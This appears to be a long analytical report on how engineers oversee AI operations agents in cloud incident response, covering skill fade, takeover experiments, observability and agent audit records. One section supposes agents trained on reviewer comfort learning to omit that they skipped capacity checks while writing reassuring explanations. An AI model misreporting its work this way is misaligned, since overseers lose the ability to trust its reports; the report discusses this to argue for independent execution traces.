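The more incidents an operations agent resolves, the less practice its overseers get, and the incidents that still reach them will tend to be ones the agent couldn't solve. How much worse people become at diagnosing incidents is less clear. In laboratory experiments, people often perform worse after automation fails if it had been doing more of the work. Studies of trained professionals in realistic simulators have mixed results, and the experiments in which people take over from automation are too short to show whether skills fade.

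### Bainbridge's argument

In the early 1980s, computers were taking over the control of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought this could add to the problems with human operators that engineers hoped to remove. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts from the premise that designers automate whatever they know how to automate, so operators get an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. This is close to true by definition. Whether those tasks are hard for people is an empirical question, because an AI agent may fail at an easy task only because it lacks a permission.

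Her next premise is that operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. This is also an empirical claim, and the outages described earlier mostly support it. She then argues that skills fade without use, and that people develop useful knowledge of a process only by applying it and seeing the results. The whole argument depends on skills fading, because if people could still diagnose faults after years without practice, leaving them only the rare cases would do little harm.

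Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Some operators seem to have felt the loss of practice. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Engineers can lose practice quickly. Suppose ten engineers share 100 incidents a year, 90 routine and ten hard, and the company introduces an agent that resolves 80 of the routine ones.

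| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine incidents left to engineers | 90 | 10 |
| Hard incidents left to engineers | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents per engineer per year | 10 | 2 |
| Share that are hard | 10% | 50% |

The hard incidents are no harder than before, but each engineer now handles one a year and almost nothing in between. The company may still be better off. If a routine incident lasts an hour and a hard one six hours, the 100 incidents used to take 150 hours in total. If the agent needs five minutes for each of the 80 it handles, the total falls to about 77 hours. Lost skill would cancel that saving only if the hard incidents came to last more than 13 hours each. But customers may mind seven extra hours of a major outage more than eight short outages.

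The argument also assumes that routine incidents teach engineers what they need for the hard ones, which is partly true. An engineer who clears full disks learns where the logs are and what normal traffic looks like, but learns little about how two programs can leave a DNS record empty.

### Three ways to be unprepared

An engineer who takes over from an agent may be out of practice, may not know what has happened so far, or may believe a wrong diagnosis from the agent. These problems develop at different speeds and need different remedies, though warnings about automation often combine them.

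| Problem | What the engineer lacks | How soon it can develop |
|---|---|---|
| Faded skill | Recent practice in diagnosis | Probably months or years |
| No picture of the system | Knowledge of its current state and recent events | Minutes |
| Excessive trust | A reason to doubt the agent's answer | A single incident |

Bainbridge's evidence on skill comes from studies of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct themselves. This shows that practice improves control, but not how quickly people lose the skill. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) lists reports of lost skills among pilots and drivers, and argues that AI will have the same effect because people will still have to correct its mistakes.

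The evidence on lost knowledge probably applies to cloud operations better than the evidence on fine valve timing, which has no close equivalent there. Bainbridge compares the loss of knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Cloud systems also keep changing, so an engineer who last investigated the checkout service a year ago may remember it perfectly and still be wrong about how it works now.

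Bainbridge also worried about people who never acquire the skill. The operators who monitored automated plants in 1983 had learned by running them manually, and she doubted that their successors could be as skilled. A company that introduces an agent this year will similarly have engineers with years of practice, so its first results may look better than its results a decade later.

### Experiments on taking over

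Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied sudden takeovers in a 1995 experiment. *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) reports that people in the study who kept a larger part in decisions were more aware of the situation and better able to do the task by hand when they had to. A later meta-analysis converted the results to rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The degree of automation had a correlation of about −0.84 with both performance after the failure and awareness.

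*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a larger comparison. Thirty students watched colored boxes move toward the center of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for removing boxes and lost points for any that reached the center, and there were always more boxes than they could remove. The researchers compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the levels in between, the student and the computer divided the work of monitoring the screen, proposing strategies, choosing one and carrying it out.

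Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times without warning, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the researchers asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

The students handled the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer carried it out, either with their help or alone. They did worse when the computer also helped propose strategies. Endsley and Kaber's later *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) seems to report the same experiment and covers the failures. According to Willems and Heiney, students recovered better if they had still helped carry out the task, and worse if the automation had let them line up many targets in advance.

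The students' skills couldn't have faded in ten minutes, so loss of skill can't explain these results. The students may have lost track of the boxes, but that can't fully explain the results, because awareness was better at some of the higher levels of automation. Switching suddenly from one way of working to another may itself take time.

The plant operators Bainbridge describes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, because they knew they needed this before they could control it. When an agent fails to solve an incident and pages an engineer, the engineer gets no such time. If the agent in the online shop has already restarted the stock service, added six servers and moved half of the traffic, the engineer has to work out both what originally went wrong and what state the shop is in now, while customers wait. This will take less time if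 the agent hands over its whole investigation, as Google's does, but someone still has to read and understand it.

The arrangement that worked best for the students is nearly the reverse of how many companies introduce AI. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's levels of autonomy. At the first level above manual work, software monitors and investigates, while a person decides on the repair and carries it out. The person still practices repair but gets less practice at diagnosis. But the comparison is loose, because the students could see every box and had no hidden cause to find.

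### Do the results hold for professionals?

The evidence is less consistent in studies of trained staff using realistic equipment. In general, more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The American engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supported this pattern. The degree of automation had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a failure.

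The second figure comes from only nine experiments. Five showed the expected decline, three showed almost no relationship and one showed the opposite. The analysis also used only the order of the results, so it doesn't show how many minutes or errors a failure added. The decline looked much steeper, at −0.90, in studies where automation chose actions as well as analyzing information. But only two of those studies seem to have measured performance after a failure, which is too few to support a precise boundary.

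Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) instead tested licensed nuclear power plant crews, who followed realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different amounts of computer support. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found no sign that the crews handled failures worse.

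Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue. They pointed out that the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the computer support kept working, so more support could reasonably have helped. They also objected that the awareness test covered which measurements mattered instead of what their values were. In the shop, an engineer might know that the supply of database connections is important without knowing that it has run out. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference, and the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues don't claim that the effect exists in nuclear plants, and they call the question open.

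Both sides describe situations that occur in the cloud. When a server fails and the agent works, the incident resembles Jamieson and Skraaning's test, and engineers will probably do better with more help. The lumberjack effect concerns incidents where the agent is wrong or unavailable, which should be less common but require people to diagnose the failure themselves.

In another exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning follow Charles Perrow in arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks can't predict what people will do in complex systems. If they are right, a student losing track of colored boxes is weak evidence of how an engineer will perform in an outage. The same reasoning limits what nuclear simulator studies can show about cloud operations, where most possible failures have no operating procedure.

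Air traffic controllers are a useful intermediate case because they manage many aircraft at once. Willems and Heiney tested 16 certified controllers with paper records, with electronic records that flagged conflicts between aircraft, and with a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try new routes. As automation increased, the controllers' awareness generally fell and their workload rose. The controllers who planned ahead spent more time looking at the tool and less at the radar. In an outage, an engineer who reads an agent's report instead of the graphs may lose track of the system in the same way.

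Yet where expert observers noticed a difference between conditions, they rated the controllers' work better with more automation and less traffic. Lower awareness therefore doesn't always lead to worse results, at least while the automation is working. The controllers were also new to the tool, so some of the extra workload may have disappeared with practice.

### Believing the machine

*Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) tested how people respond when a computer states its confidence in a decision. The higher the stated confidence, the more often people accepted a wrong decision and the less information they looked at first. This probably applies well to diagnostic agents, because their reports are fluent and cite evidence, and an engineer under pressure has good reason to stop searching once a report seems convincing. Someone who has seen the real fault before, as Alex Palcuie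 had with the broken cache, is more likely to doubt such a report.

People are also poor judges of how well they understand a situation. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very weak relationship between people's actual awareness and how they rated it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% thought the company's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% said they had become more complacent. Both could be true of the same driver at different times. Engineers may likewise not know whether an agent has made them less attentive.

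Endsley has proposed an "automation conundrum", in which people overseeing automation become less likely to notice when it goes wrong as it becomes more reliable. In her 2023 paper, she describes AI as still not very intelligent and bad at novel problems. That description is out of date, but the conundrum doesn't depend on it and, if anything, applies more strongly to better AI.

Better AI can leave fewer unnoticed mistakes even when engineers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses ten of every 100 incidents and engineers catch half of those errors, so five go unnoticed. If a newer agent misdiagnoses only two, but engineers trust it so much that they catch just 5% of its errors, fewer than two go unnoticed. Each of those may last longer, because engineers don't expect it and haven't recently practiced looking for one. Greater reliability therefore seems to make unnoticed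 mistakes rarer but more severe, and total harm rises only if the added severity outweighs the drop in number.

Trusting automation too little also causes problems. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer's help made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. The air traffic controllers trusted their tool least when traffic was heavy, although its calculations hadn't changed. Telling engineers to double-check everything an agent reports could therefore use up most of the time the agent saves.

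### What reliability engineers report

Engineers who run online services have begun to describe these problems in their own work. This testimony comes mostly from people with something to sell or promote. An August 2026 InfoQ article, *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, reports a discussion among people from Uptime Labs, which runs simulated incidents for engineers; Chime, a financial company; and Rootly, which makes incident software. The participants expect engineers to get less practice as AI handles the easy incidents, and to lose context because they join only after AI has done much of the investigation. They also warn that people may remain responsible for decisions they no longer have the expertise to make.

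The article also reports research discussed by the engineer J. Paul Reed, in which people with correct AI diagnoses did substantially better than people without AI, while those with misleading ones did significantly worse. The article gives no sample size or figures, so it supports little more than the direction of the effect. In *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, a talk at a conference in March 2026, the incident manager Redick (2026) says he has "witnessed countless times" how engineers waste minutes of an outage on false positives. He doesn't say how often the tools were right, so his account doesn't show whether they slow engineers down overall.

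AI also writes a growing share of the code that fails. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that companies aim for up to four times as many code changes, and they expect that reviewers who try to read every line will get tired and approve changes without properly checking them. They recommend that engineers review designs and policies instead. This may be the only practical choice, but during an outage, engineers may have no colleague to ask who wrote the faulty code or has even read it.

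More code could also give engineers more practice, because it could cause more incidents. According to the InfoQ article, the number of incidents depends on how many changes a company makes and how likely each is to cause a failure. If changes quadruple and each becomes half as risky, incidents double. In the earlier example, an agent that still resolved 80% of incidents would then leave each engineer with four a year instead of two.

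### The case against preserving old skills

Google's engineers largely reject the idea that people should keep up these skills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that trying to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive" once AI does the basic work of mitigation. They want engineers to set limits for agents, check the data that agents are tested on, and design safer systems. Skills do become obsolete, and few people regret that programmers no longer use punched cards. Practicing a task that software does well also takes time away from preventing the next outage.

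AI could also help people understand systems they rarely touch. A responder can ask it to explain unfamiliar code or find the services that depend on a failing one, tasks that once required waking a specialist. Google has built software that uses chat messages, notes and commands to reconstruct what responders did in past incidents, including the theories they considered. If the engineer who best understands a payment system resigns, these reconstructions could preserve much of her reasoning. Postmortems usually preserve less of it, and someone has to write them.

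However, Google's system still depends on people who can diagnose failures, because its agent passes the incidents it can't solve to them. Experts also confirm the correct answers that Google uses to test its agents. To save time, the software suggests which repairs worked, and the on-call engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. An engineer who has lost the ability to judge these suggestions will probably accept a wrong one, and the mistake will then become part of the standard for future agents. Google will also have fewer new human investigations to draw on as agents take over more incidents.

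Google's position therefore makes most sense for tasks that people will never have to do again. Nobody needs to practice moving traffic by hand if the tools do it reliably and a working alternative exists. Diagnosis is harder to give up while agents still refer their failures to people. According to the InfoQ article, the US standards agency NIST found in 2026 that there was too little research on how people and AI influence each other's decisions over time, so neither Google nor its critics have much direct evidence.

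### Practice without an outage

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them a simulator. Cloud teams could similarly let people diagnose some routine incidents without the agent, but customers would have to wait while staff practice. A team can avoid this delay by replaying the recorded telemetry of an incident the agent has already resolved and asking an engineer to find the cause without seeing the agent's answer. If someone has confirmed that answer, the engineer gets feedback, which Bainbridge considered essential.

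In the earlier example, the agent handled 80 routine incidents that would otherwise have gone to ten engineers. If each would have taken one engineer an hour, replaying them all would take 80 hours, as much time as the agent saved. The engineers could schedule the replays for quiet periods, but to keep some of the time saved, the company would have to replay only the most instructive incidents.

Studies that Bainbridge cites suggest that people can practice recognizing some faults from still pictures of a control panel, but only faults visible in a steady state. To learn to recognize a fault by how readings change, trainees need a simulator that runs over time. Cloudflare's engineers would have learned little from a single screenshot in November 2025, because the useful clue was the timing of the errors. Learning to recognize known faults also didn't prepare people for unknown ones or teach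 them which remedy to choose.

People can't rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. She thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions ran out. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the whole field of human factors, which tends to treat variation in how people work as a weakness to remove. It argues that training, procedures and automation succeed only because people adapt them to circumstances. A drill that marks engineers down for leaving the script would discourage such adaptation.

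When people have only minutes to deal with a failure, though, a fixed response can be what they need. Bainbridge says that a well-practiced reaction can give people more time, as long as they rehearse it often and it covers every possible kind of failure. The London data center staff who rehearse their emergency power procedure are preparing for such a failure. In most software outages, responders have longer to think but far more possible causes to consider.

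The participants in the InfoQ discussion recommend several kinds of exercise. In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through an imaginary incident. On a game day, the team responds to a planned failure, and in chaos engineering it deliberately breaks parts of a real system to see what happens. AI could make such exercises cheaper. Software like SREGym, which was built to test AI agents, could test people too, and a model could play the customers and managers who keep asking for updates.

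The article has no data on whether any of this shortens later outages. Companies could collect some by giving engineers an unfamiliar fault twice a year and timing how long they take to find it without the agent. If the times rise as the agent takes over more incidents, the engineers' skills are probably fading. If the times stay the same but engineers still struggle in real outages, more drills may not help much, because the problem is more likely that engineers join late or trust the agent's first answer.

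## What would overseers need to see to find a fault quickly?

To find a fault, an overseer needs at least one signal that looks different for that fault than for the other plausible ones. If two faults produce the same readings, collecting more of those readings won't show which one occurred. Control engineers worked out an exact version of this idea around 1960, and a rougher version is useful for software.

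### When more data cannot help

The engineer Rudolf Kalman called a system observable if someone who watches its outputs for long enough can work out its internal state. He gave an exact test for linear systems, in which the state *x* is a list of *n* numbers that changes by a fixed rule:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*)
*y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*)

The matrix *A* describes how the state, a list of *n* numbers, changes at each step, and *C* describes how the sensor readings depend on the state. The test stacks the matrices *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if and only if the stack has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its rows are linearly independent. Each row gives one equation for the starting state, and solving for *n* unknowns takes *n* independent equations.

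Suppose two servers each have a backlog of orders, each server halves its backlog every minute, and the only sensor reports the total.

```text
A = | 0.5  0   |     C = | 1  1 |     stack = | 1    1   |
    | 0    0.5 |                              | 0.5  0.5 |
```

The second row is half of the first, so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable. Backlogs of 800 and 200 produce totals of 1,000, 500 and 250, and so do backlogs of 200 and 800. An engineer watching only the total could not tell which server is in trouble, however long they watched. A second sensor on the first server adds the row (1, 0), which raises the rank to 2, and its first reading is enough to show which server it is.

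Watching the total backlog over time does help if the servers clear their backlogs at different rates. Suppose the first server halves its backlog each minute and the second cuts its backlog to a fifth. Backlogs of 800 and 200 then give a total of 440 after one minute, while 200 and 800 give 260. The five-minute pattern in Cloudflare's errors in November 2025 was a similar clue, because an attack would probably not have followed it.

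However, the rank test ignores measurement error. If the first server keeps 50% of its backlog each minute and the second keeps 49%, the total is enough in theory to work out both backlogs. But the two cases give totals of 498 and 492 after a minute, and an error of only 10 in that reading would shift the estimate of the first backlog by 1,000, so the second sensor is still worth having.

### Faults that look alike

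Engineers seldom have equations for a large online service, but they can list known faults and the signals that each one produces, which together form its signature. The online shop might have these:

| Fault | Customers get errors | Checkout runs out of connections | Database is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway sends requests to the wrong address | Yes | No | No |
| The database is overloaded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
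| Checkout leaks connections | Yes | Yes | No |
| There are more shoppers than the connections can serve | Yes | Yes | No |

The first signal can raise an alarm but can't help locate the fault, because all four faults produce it. The last two faults produce the same signals but need different remedies. Extra servers would solve a shortage caused by too many shoppers, but would only delay the effects of a leak. A fourth signal, the longest time any connection has been in use, would distinguish them. A leaked connection stays in use for minutes, while a normal request finishes in about a second.

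A similar ambiguity arose during the July 2026 outage in Azure's West US region. According to Barua, some machines in MongoDB's cloud database service appeared to be down when they weren't. If the network between a monitor and a working machine fails, the monitor gets no answer, so the machine looks the same to the monitor as one that has stopped.

Kalman's test assumes that the equations are known and fixed, but automation changes a cloud service even during an incident. A table of signatures also covers only the faults people have thought of, and several of the longest outages involved interactions nobody had anticipated. However, responders need to reconstruct only enough of the system's state to choose a remedy, which is less than Kalman's test requires. They don't need to distinguish two faults that have the same signature and the same remedy. A team with 12 known faults could check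 all 66 pairs in an afternoon or two and add a signal wherever two faults look alike but need different repairs. For faults that aren't on the list, responders need more general records.

### Following a request and its callers

A trace works by passing an identifier along with each request. The gateway gives the request a random trace number and records its own work as a span, a timed step with its own identifier. When it calls checkout, it sends both identifiers, and checkout records a new span that names the gateway's span as its parent. Software later collects all the spans with the same trace number and arranges them by parent. The shop's slow but successful payment would look like this:

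```text
span   parent   service    start     length
a1     –        gateway    0.00 s    0.52 s
b2     a1       checkout   0.01 s    0.50 s
c3     b2       stock      0.02 s    0.30 s   timed out
d4     b2       stock      0.33 s    0.15 s   ok
```

If one service doesn't pass the identifiers on, the trace breaks there, and the later spans seem to belong to an unrelated request. Full coverage used to require changes to every program. On October 30, 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that captures metrics and traces from running Linux programs without changing their source code. It mainly uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the operating system. The tool should help most with old services that no team wants to modify.

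Traces also show what is calling a service. In Azure's Sweden Central incident, Microsoft needed more than six hours to identify the service that was flooding a shared backend with requests. With a count of requests by caller, engineers could probably have identified it within minutes. Even a sample of one request in a thousand would be enough, because most of the sampled requests would come from the service causing the flood. Finding that service earlier might not have shortened the outage, however, because a faulty health check was the main reason it lasted so long.

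### One record of every change

A useful change record covers every team and every kind of change, including automated jobs, expired restrictions and changes that failed or never finished. The software should write an entry before it acts and update it with the result, much as a database logs a change before making it. If it writes an entry only when it finishes, a change that breaks something halfway through will leave no entry. Surfing Complexity's best guess is that this kept the repair in West US out of the event log.

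Responders also need to search the record by what a change could affect, not only by who made it. In Sweden Central, engineers reviewed the deployments of the wrong service. A search for recent changes to anything that calls the backend would have included the right deployment.

This kind of search also helps when AI agents make many changes. If only 5% of 2,000 daily changes involve components connected to the failing service, the expected number that would turn up by coincidence in any five minutes drops from about seven to about 0.35, and a change just before the failure is a strong suspect again. But maps of these connections are incomplete, and the AWS and Azure outages often spread in ways that engineers had not foreseen, so it is safer for the software to list connected changes first than to hide the rest.

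### From a person's request to its effect

To find the kind of error that caused the West US outage, responders need to see the request, the exact action that software produced from it, and the effect, all under one identifier.

| Stage | What the West US record could have contained |
|---|---|
| Request | Isolate one optical device for a repair |
| Compiled action | Isolate every optical device on this list |
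| Check | Each device passed when tested separately |
| Observed effect | Routes withdrawn from many devices at 14:44 |

Software can compare the first two rows without understanding networks. If a request covers one device and the compiled action covers dozens, that alone deserves attention. The same comparison could have caught Cloudflare's clean-up job in February 2026, if engineers had recorded how many prefixes customers had asked to remove and how many the job was about to delete. Some requests legitimately expand into hundreds of actions, so comparing each request with earlier ones of the same type would raise fewer false alarms than a fixed limit.

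The last row has to come from a measurement, because an "ok" from a tool usually means only that a system accepted its command. To know what happened, an engineer needs the routes, prefixes or error rates from before and after the command.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google requires any system its agents use to support a dry run, which predicts the outcome and extent of an action before anything changes. People can then read the compiled action before it can do harm. But the accuracy of the prediction depends on the model behind it. A dry run that tested Azure's devices separately would have approved the West US request, just as the safety check did.

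### Monitoring from outside

Monitoring should keep working when the service it watches fails. It needs at least its own network path, login system and way to find addresses. Buying a second tool doesn't guarantee this independence. During the West US outage, Datadog, an independent monitoring company, warned that its Azure metrics might be late because they came through an Azure interface that was partly down.

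The best arrangement tests a service from both inside and outside its region. If a test succeeds from inside but fails from outside, the fault is probably in the path to the machines rather than in the machines themselves. The additional test is equivalent to Kalman's second sensor, and it would have distinguished MongoDB's unreachable machines from failed ones.

Customers are another independent source of information. Google has an AI system called Detectr that reads social media posts, support requests and product forums, groups similar complaints, discards irrelevant ones and writes a report of each likely outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has reduced the time customers are affected by outages by hundreds of hours in total, though they don't explain how they calculated this. Complaints can reveal a failure that every internal monitor has missed, but a customer whose payment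 fails can't tell which component caused the problem.

### What the automation will do next

Woods and Sarter found that pilots were most at risk of surprises when automation acted on its own and told them little about its present and future actions. For the shop, a display that addressed this might look like the following:

```text
autoscaler     now:   adding 6 checkout servers, 2 ready
               next:  4 more at 14:20 if errors stay above 5%
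health check   now:   restarted 31 servers in 10 minutes
               why:   servers could not connect to the database
```

Responders in Sweden Central lacked something close to the second entry, and they took more than five and a half hours to change the health check that kept restarting servers. Microsoft does not say when they first noticed the restarts. With a display that gave the number and the reason together, they might have found the health check hours earlier, perhaps saving more time than any other measure discussed here.

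A view of future actions could also have helped before the Azure gateway incident a day later. A restriction expired and released many updates at once, and the system must have stored the expiry date somewhere. An entry such as "400 gateways will restart when the restriction ends tonight" (the number is invented) would have given engineers a chance to spread out the restarts.

An AI agent's next action is harder to display because it depends on what the agent finds. Google's AI Operator shows its reasoning and current step on a shared screen, where the on-call engineer can comment or redirect it. An agent can also publish a plan, but the plan is likely to change.

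### What an AI agent should leave behind

Suppose an agent enlarges the shop's pool of database connections at 2 a.m. An administrative log that contains only an engineer's name and the word "ok" would be of little use. This invented record is much better:

```text
identity     shop-ops agent, version 4.1, run 7731
authority    started by mlopez; may change checkout settings; approved by dchen at 02:13
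inputs       alert 5521; connection graph 01:40–02:12; note "slow checkout", version 3
tool calls   read_metrics (ok); read_note (ok); change_setting (ok)
change       checkout connections per server: 50 → 80, at 02:14:07
effect       error rate: 7.1% at 02:14, 0.4% at 02:24
undo         set connections to 50; check for later changes first
```

A separate identity lets responders distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person who started it. Google gives each agent an identity distinct from any human user's and grants access only when a task needs it. It records the agents' actions in a log that nobody can alter and that authorized staff can use to reconstruct what happened. With such a system, a responder would know that Lopez hadn't typed the command and wouldn't phone her at night to ask about it.

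The authority line shows whether the agent exceeded its permissions or used permissions that were too broad, which is what Amazon and the Financial Times disputed in the Kiro case. The record needs the inputs because graphs and notes change. If someone corrects the note the next morning, only the saved version will explain why the agent considered 80 connections a good idea. Even then, the record proves only that the agent read the note, not that the note determined its decision.

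The undo instruction can go out of date. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe this problem for software releases, where dozens of changes may follow the faulty one, and returning to the earlier version would also remove bug fixes and security patches. The agent should therefore save the exact previous value and a way to check whether anything now depends on the new one. If the agent would delete data that has no copy, the record should make clear that the deletion can't be undone before anyone approves it.

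The agent shouldn't write the whole record itself. The program that carries out its tool calls is better placed to log the identity, commands and results, because it handles them whether or not the agent mentions them.

### The state of the standards

Most companies use agents and tools from several suppliers, so their records are much easier to search if all the suppliers use the same field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide names for an agent's identifier and version, the model requested, and operations such as starting an agent or running a tool. They cover identity fairly well, but the fields for creating an agent don't include who authorized it or what it is allowed to change, so a company would have to add its own fields for these.

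The conventions are also unfinished. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to them in five consecutive releases. One change renamed the field that identifies the AI provider, so a saved search for the old name would miss newer records. Another added the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labeled them "Development", and had made no official release from there by August 21. Wang, who writes for a company that sells software for managing AI traffic, recommends using the conventions anyway, but staying on one version and testing it.

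Before shared names can appear in any records, someone has to add recording code to each agent framework. This takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code and check the resulting telemetry, while engineers review the plan and the code. That review seems necessary, because few faults appeared in the logs of the AI-written applications that Tao and colleagues tested.

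There is little direct evidence that better agent records speed up diagnosis. InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) describes a system that combines these signals with a map of services to rank possible causes. This is a sensible use of traces, but it doesn't show how to trace an agent's own mistakes. Google's reductions in mitigation time came from tools that help people interpret telemetry, so they don't isolate the effect of recording what an agent did. A company could measure that effect by replaying agent-caused failures to its engineers, giving half the engineers the full record and the other half an ordinary log, and timing how long each group takes to find the cause.

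### Why an agent's own explanation is not enough

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but they can leave things out, so this text may not be a complete record. Training could make such omissions more common.

Suppose a company rates its agents partly by how comfortable reviewers feel after reading their explanations, and trains the agents on those ratings. An agent that writes "I skipped the capacity check to save time" will score worse than one that skips the check and doesn't mention it. After a few rounds of training, the agents may write explanations that look much better but still skip the checks.

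The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping because it can include theories the agent considered and rejected. A list of commands can't show these, and an engineer who takes over would otherwise have to guess at them. Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the theories they considered, their reasons and their confidence, and it keeps a separate trace of what they executed. By comparing the two records, an overseer can notice, for example, that the reasoning mentions a capacity check but the trace contains no such command.

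### What might have helped in West US

The West US outage is a good test of these proposals because its timeline is unusually detailed. The estimates here are based on times Barua relays from Microsoft's preliminary review, but they are not Microsoft's own figures.

Engineers began to reverse the change 181 minutes into the outage. The diagnosis took at least 76 of those minutes, and they presumably spent any remaining time confirming it and preparing the reversal.

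| Improvement | What responders might have seen | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Change record with unfinished actions and exact targets | An action at 14:44 on every optical device leaving the datacenter | 61–166 min |
| Display of current automation | The same action without a search, and the failed attempts to reverse it | A few more minutes |
| Tests from inside and outside the region | Working machines behind a broken path | Part of the same time |
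| Request traces | Very little, because outside requests never arrived | Almost none |

The first estimate assumes that engineers, who were already reviewing recent changes at 14:45, would have needed 15 minutes to find the entry and believe it. If they could then have started the reversal at once, the outage would have lasted about 2 hours 11 minutes instead of 4 hours 57. If they had still needed 105 minutes to prepare, the outage would have lasted 3 hours 56 minutes. The savings overlap, so adding them would count the same minutes twice.

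Better visibility would not have shortened the 41-minute reversal or, probably, most of the 75 minutes that services then took to recover. Some customers waited even longer, as 16 of the 19 outside services that Barua tracked still had incidents open after Azure declared its own recovery.

Comparing the request with the compiled action could have saved all 297 minutes, but only if something had stopped the job before it ran. A warning that appeared at the same time as the route withdrawals would only have added another clue.

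It's easy to design the perfect record for an outage once the cause is known. The 15-minute assumption is the weakest part of the estimate, since the entry would have been one of many, and the healthy-looking links would still have been evidence against it. The size of the repair should have helped the entry stand out, because few repairs involve every device on both paths out of a datacenter.

### Cost, privacy and overload

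The most useful of these records, the change record, is also one of the cheapest to store. At 10 kilobytes each, 2,000 changes a day take up about 7 gigabytes a year, which would cost less than $4 a month at the storage price used in the Alibaba study. Persuading every team to write to the record in the same format and keeping the map of connections up to date cost more than storage. A company with a limited budget should probably start with the change record and add fuller traces where signatures are ambiguous.

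Agent records are a harder problem because the inputs may include customers' messages, passwords or business plans. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out message content and system instructions unless a company chooses to record them. Wang advises companies to decide first what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it. But without the inputs, a responder may see that an agent changed a setting and never learn what prompted the change.

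One compromise is to keep the sensitive text in a separate store, with stricter access and an earlier deletion date, and put only a reference to it in the permanent record. A company can then delete a customer's personal data on request without altering that record. But if it deletes inputs after 30 days, it will not have them for a defect like Microsoft's, which went unnoticed from July to November. The entry describing the change itself is small and rarely personal, so there is little reason not to keep it for years.

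More information can also slow people down. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's post *Automating root cause analysis at scale* (2026) says that an incident across Atlassian's hundreds of services generates an "overwhelming volume of telemetry". When Google added machine learning to its investigation dashboards, the number of findings nearly tripled (up 195%). Google still credits the dashboards with faster mitigation, perhaps because they also assess which findings are worth investigating. Without that assessment, the extra findings could easily have slowed mitigation.

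An overseer's first screen should be short. It could show the recent changes connected to the failing service, what the automation is doing and will do next, and whether tests from inside and outside give the same result. Engineers can search for everything else. A team can test this screen by hiding a known harmful change among an ordinary day's entries and timing how long an engineer who hasn't seen the change takes to find it.

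## Can overseers stop the damage before they know the cause?

Often they can, because many remedies don't require a full diagnosis. An engineer can return a service to yesterday's version without understanding the bug in today's, and an online shop can limit how many visitors it admits at once without knowing why checkout is slow. But a remedy also changes a system that is already failing, and it can make the failure worse.

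Engineers usually end serious incidents without repairing any code. *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, a study by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues presented by Satarin (2023), covers 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams. Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of them, but engineers mitigated nearly 80% without fixing either. They rolled back a change in 22.4% of cases, and in 21.1% they changed the infrastructure, for example by adding capacity or moving traffic. In Microsoft's generative AI services, Chen and colleagues attributed 21.5% of serious incidents to code bugs, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% of all serious incidents by fixing code. Another 19.7% cleared up without anyone's help.

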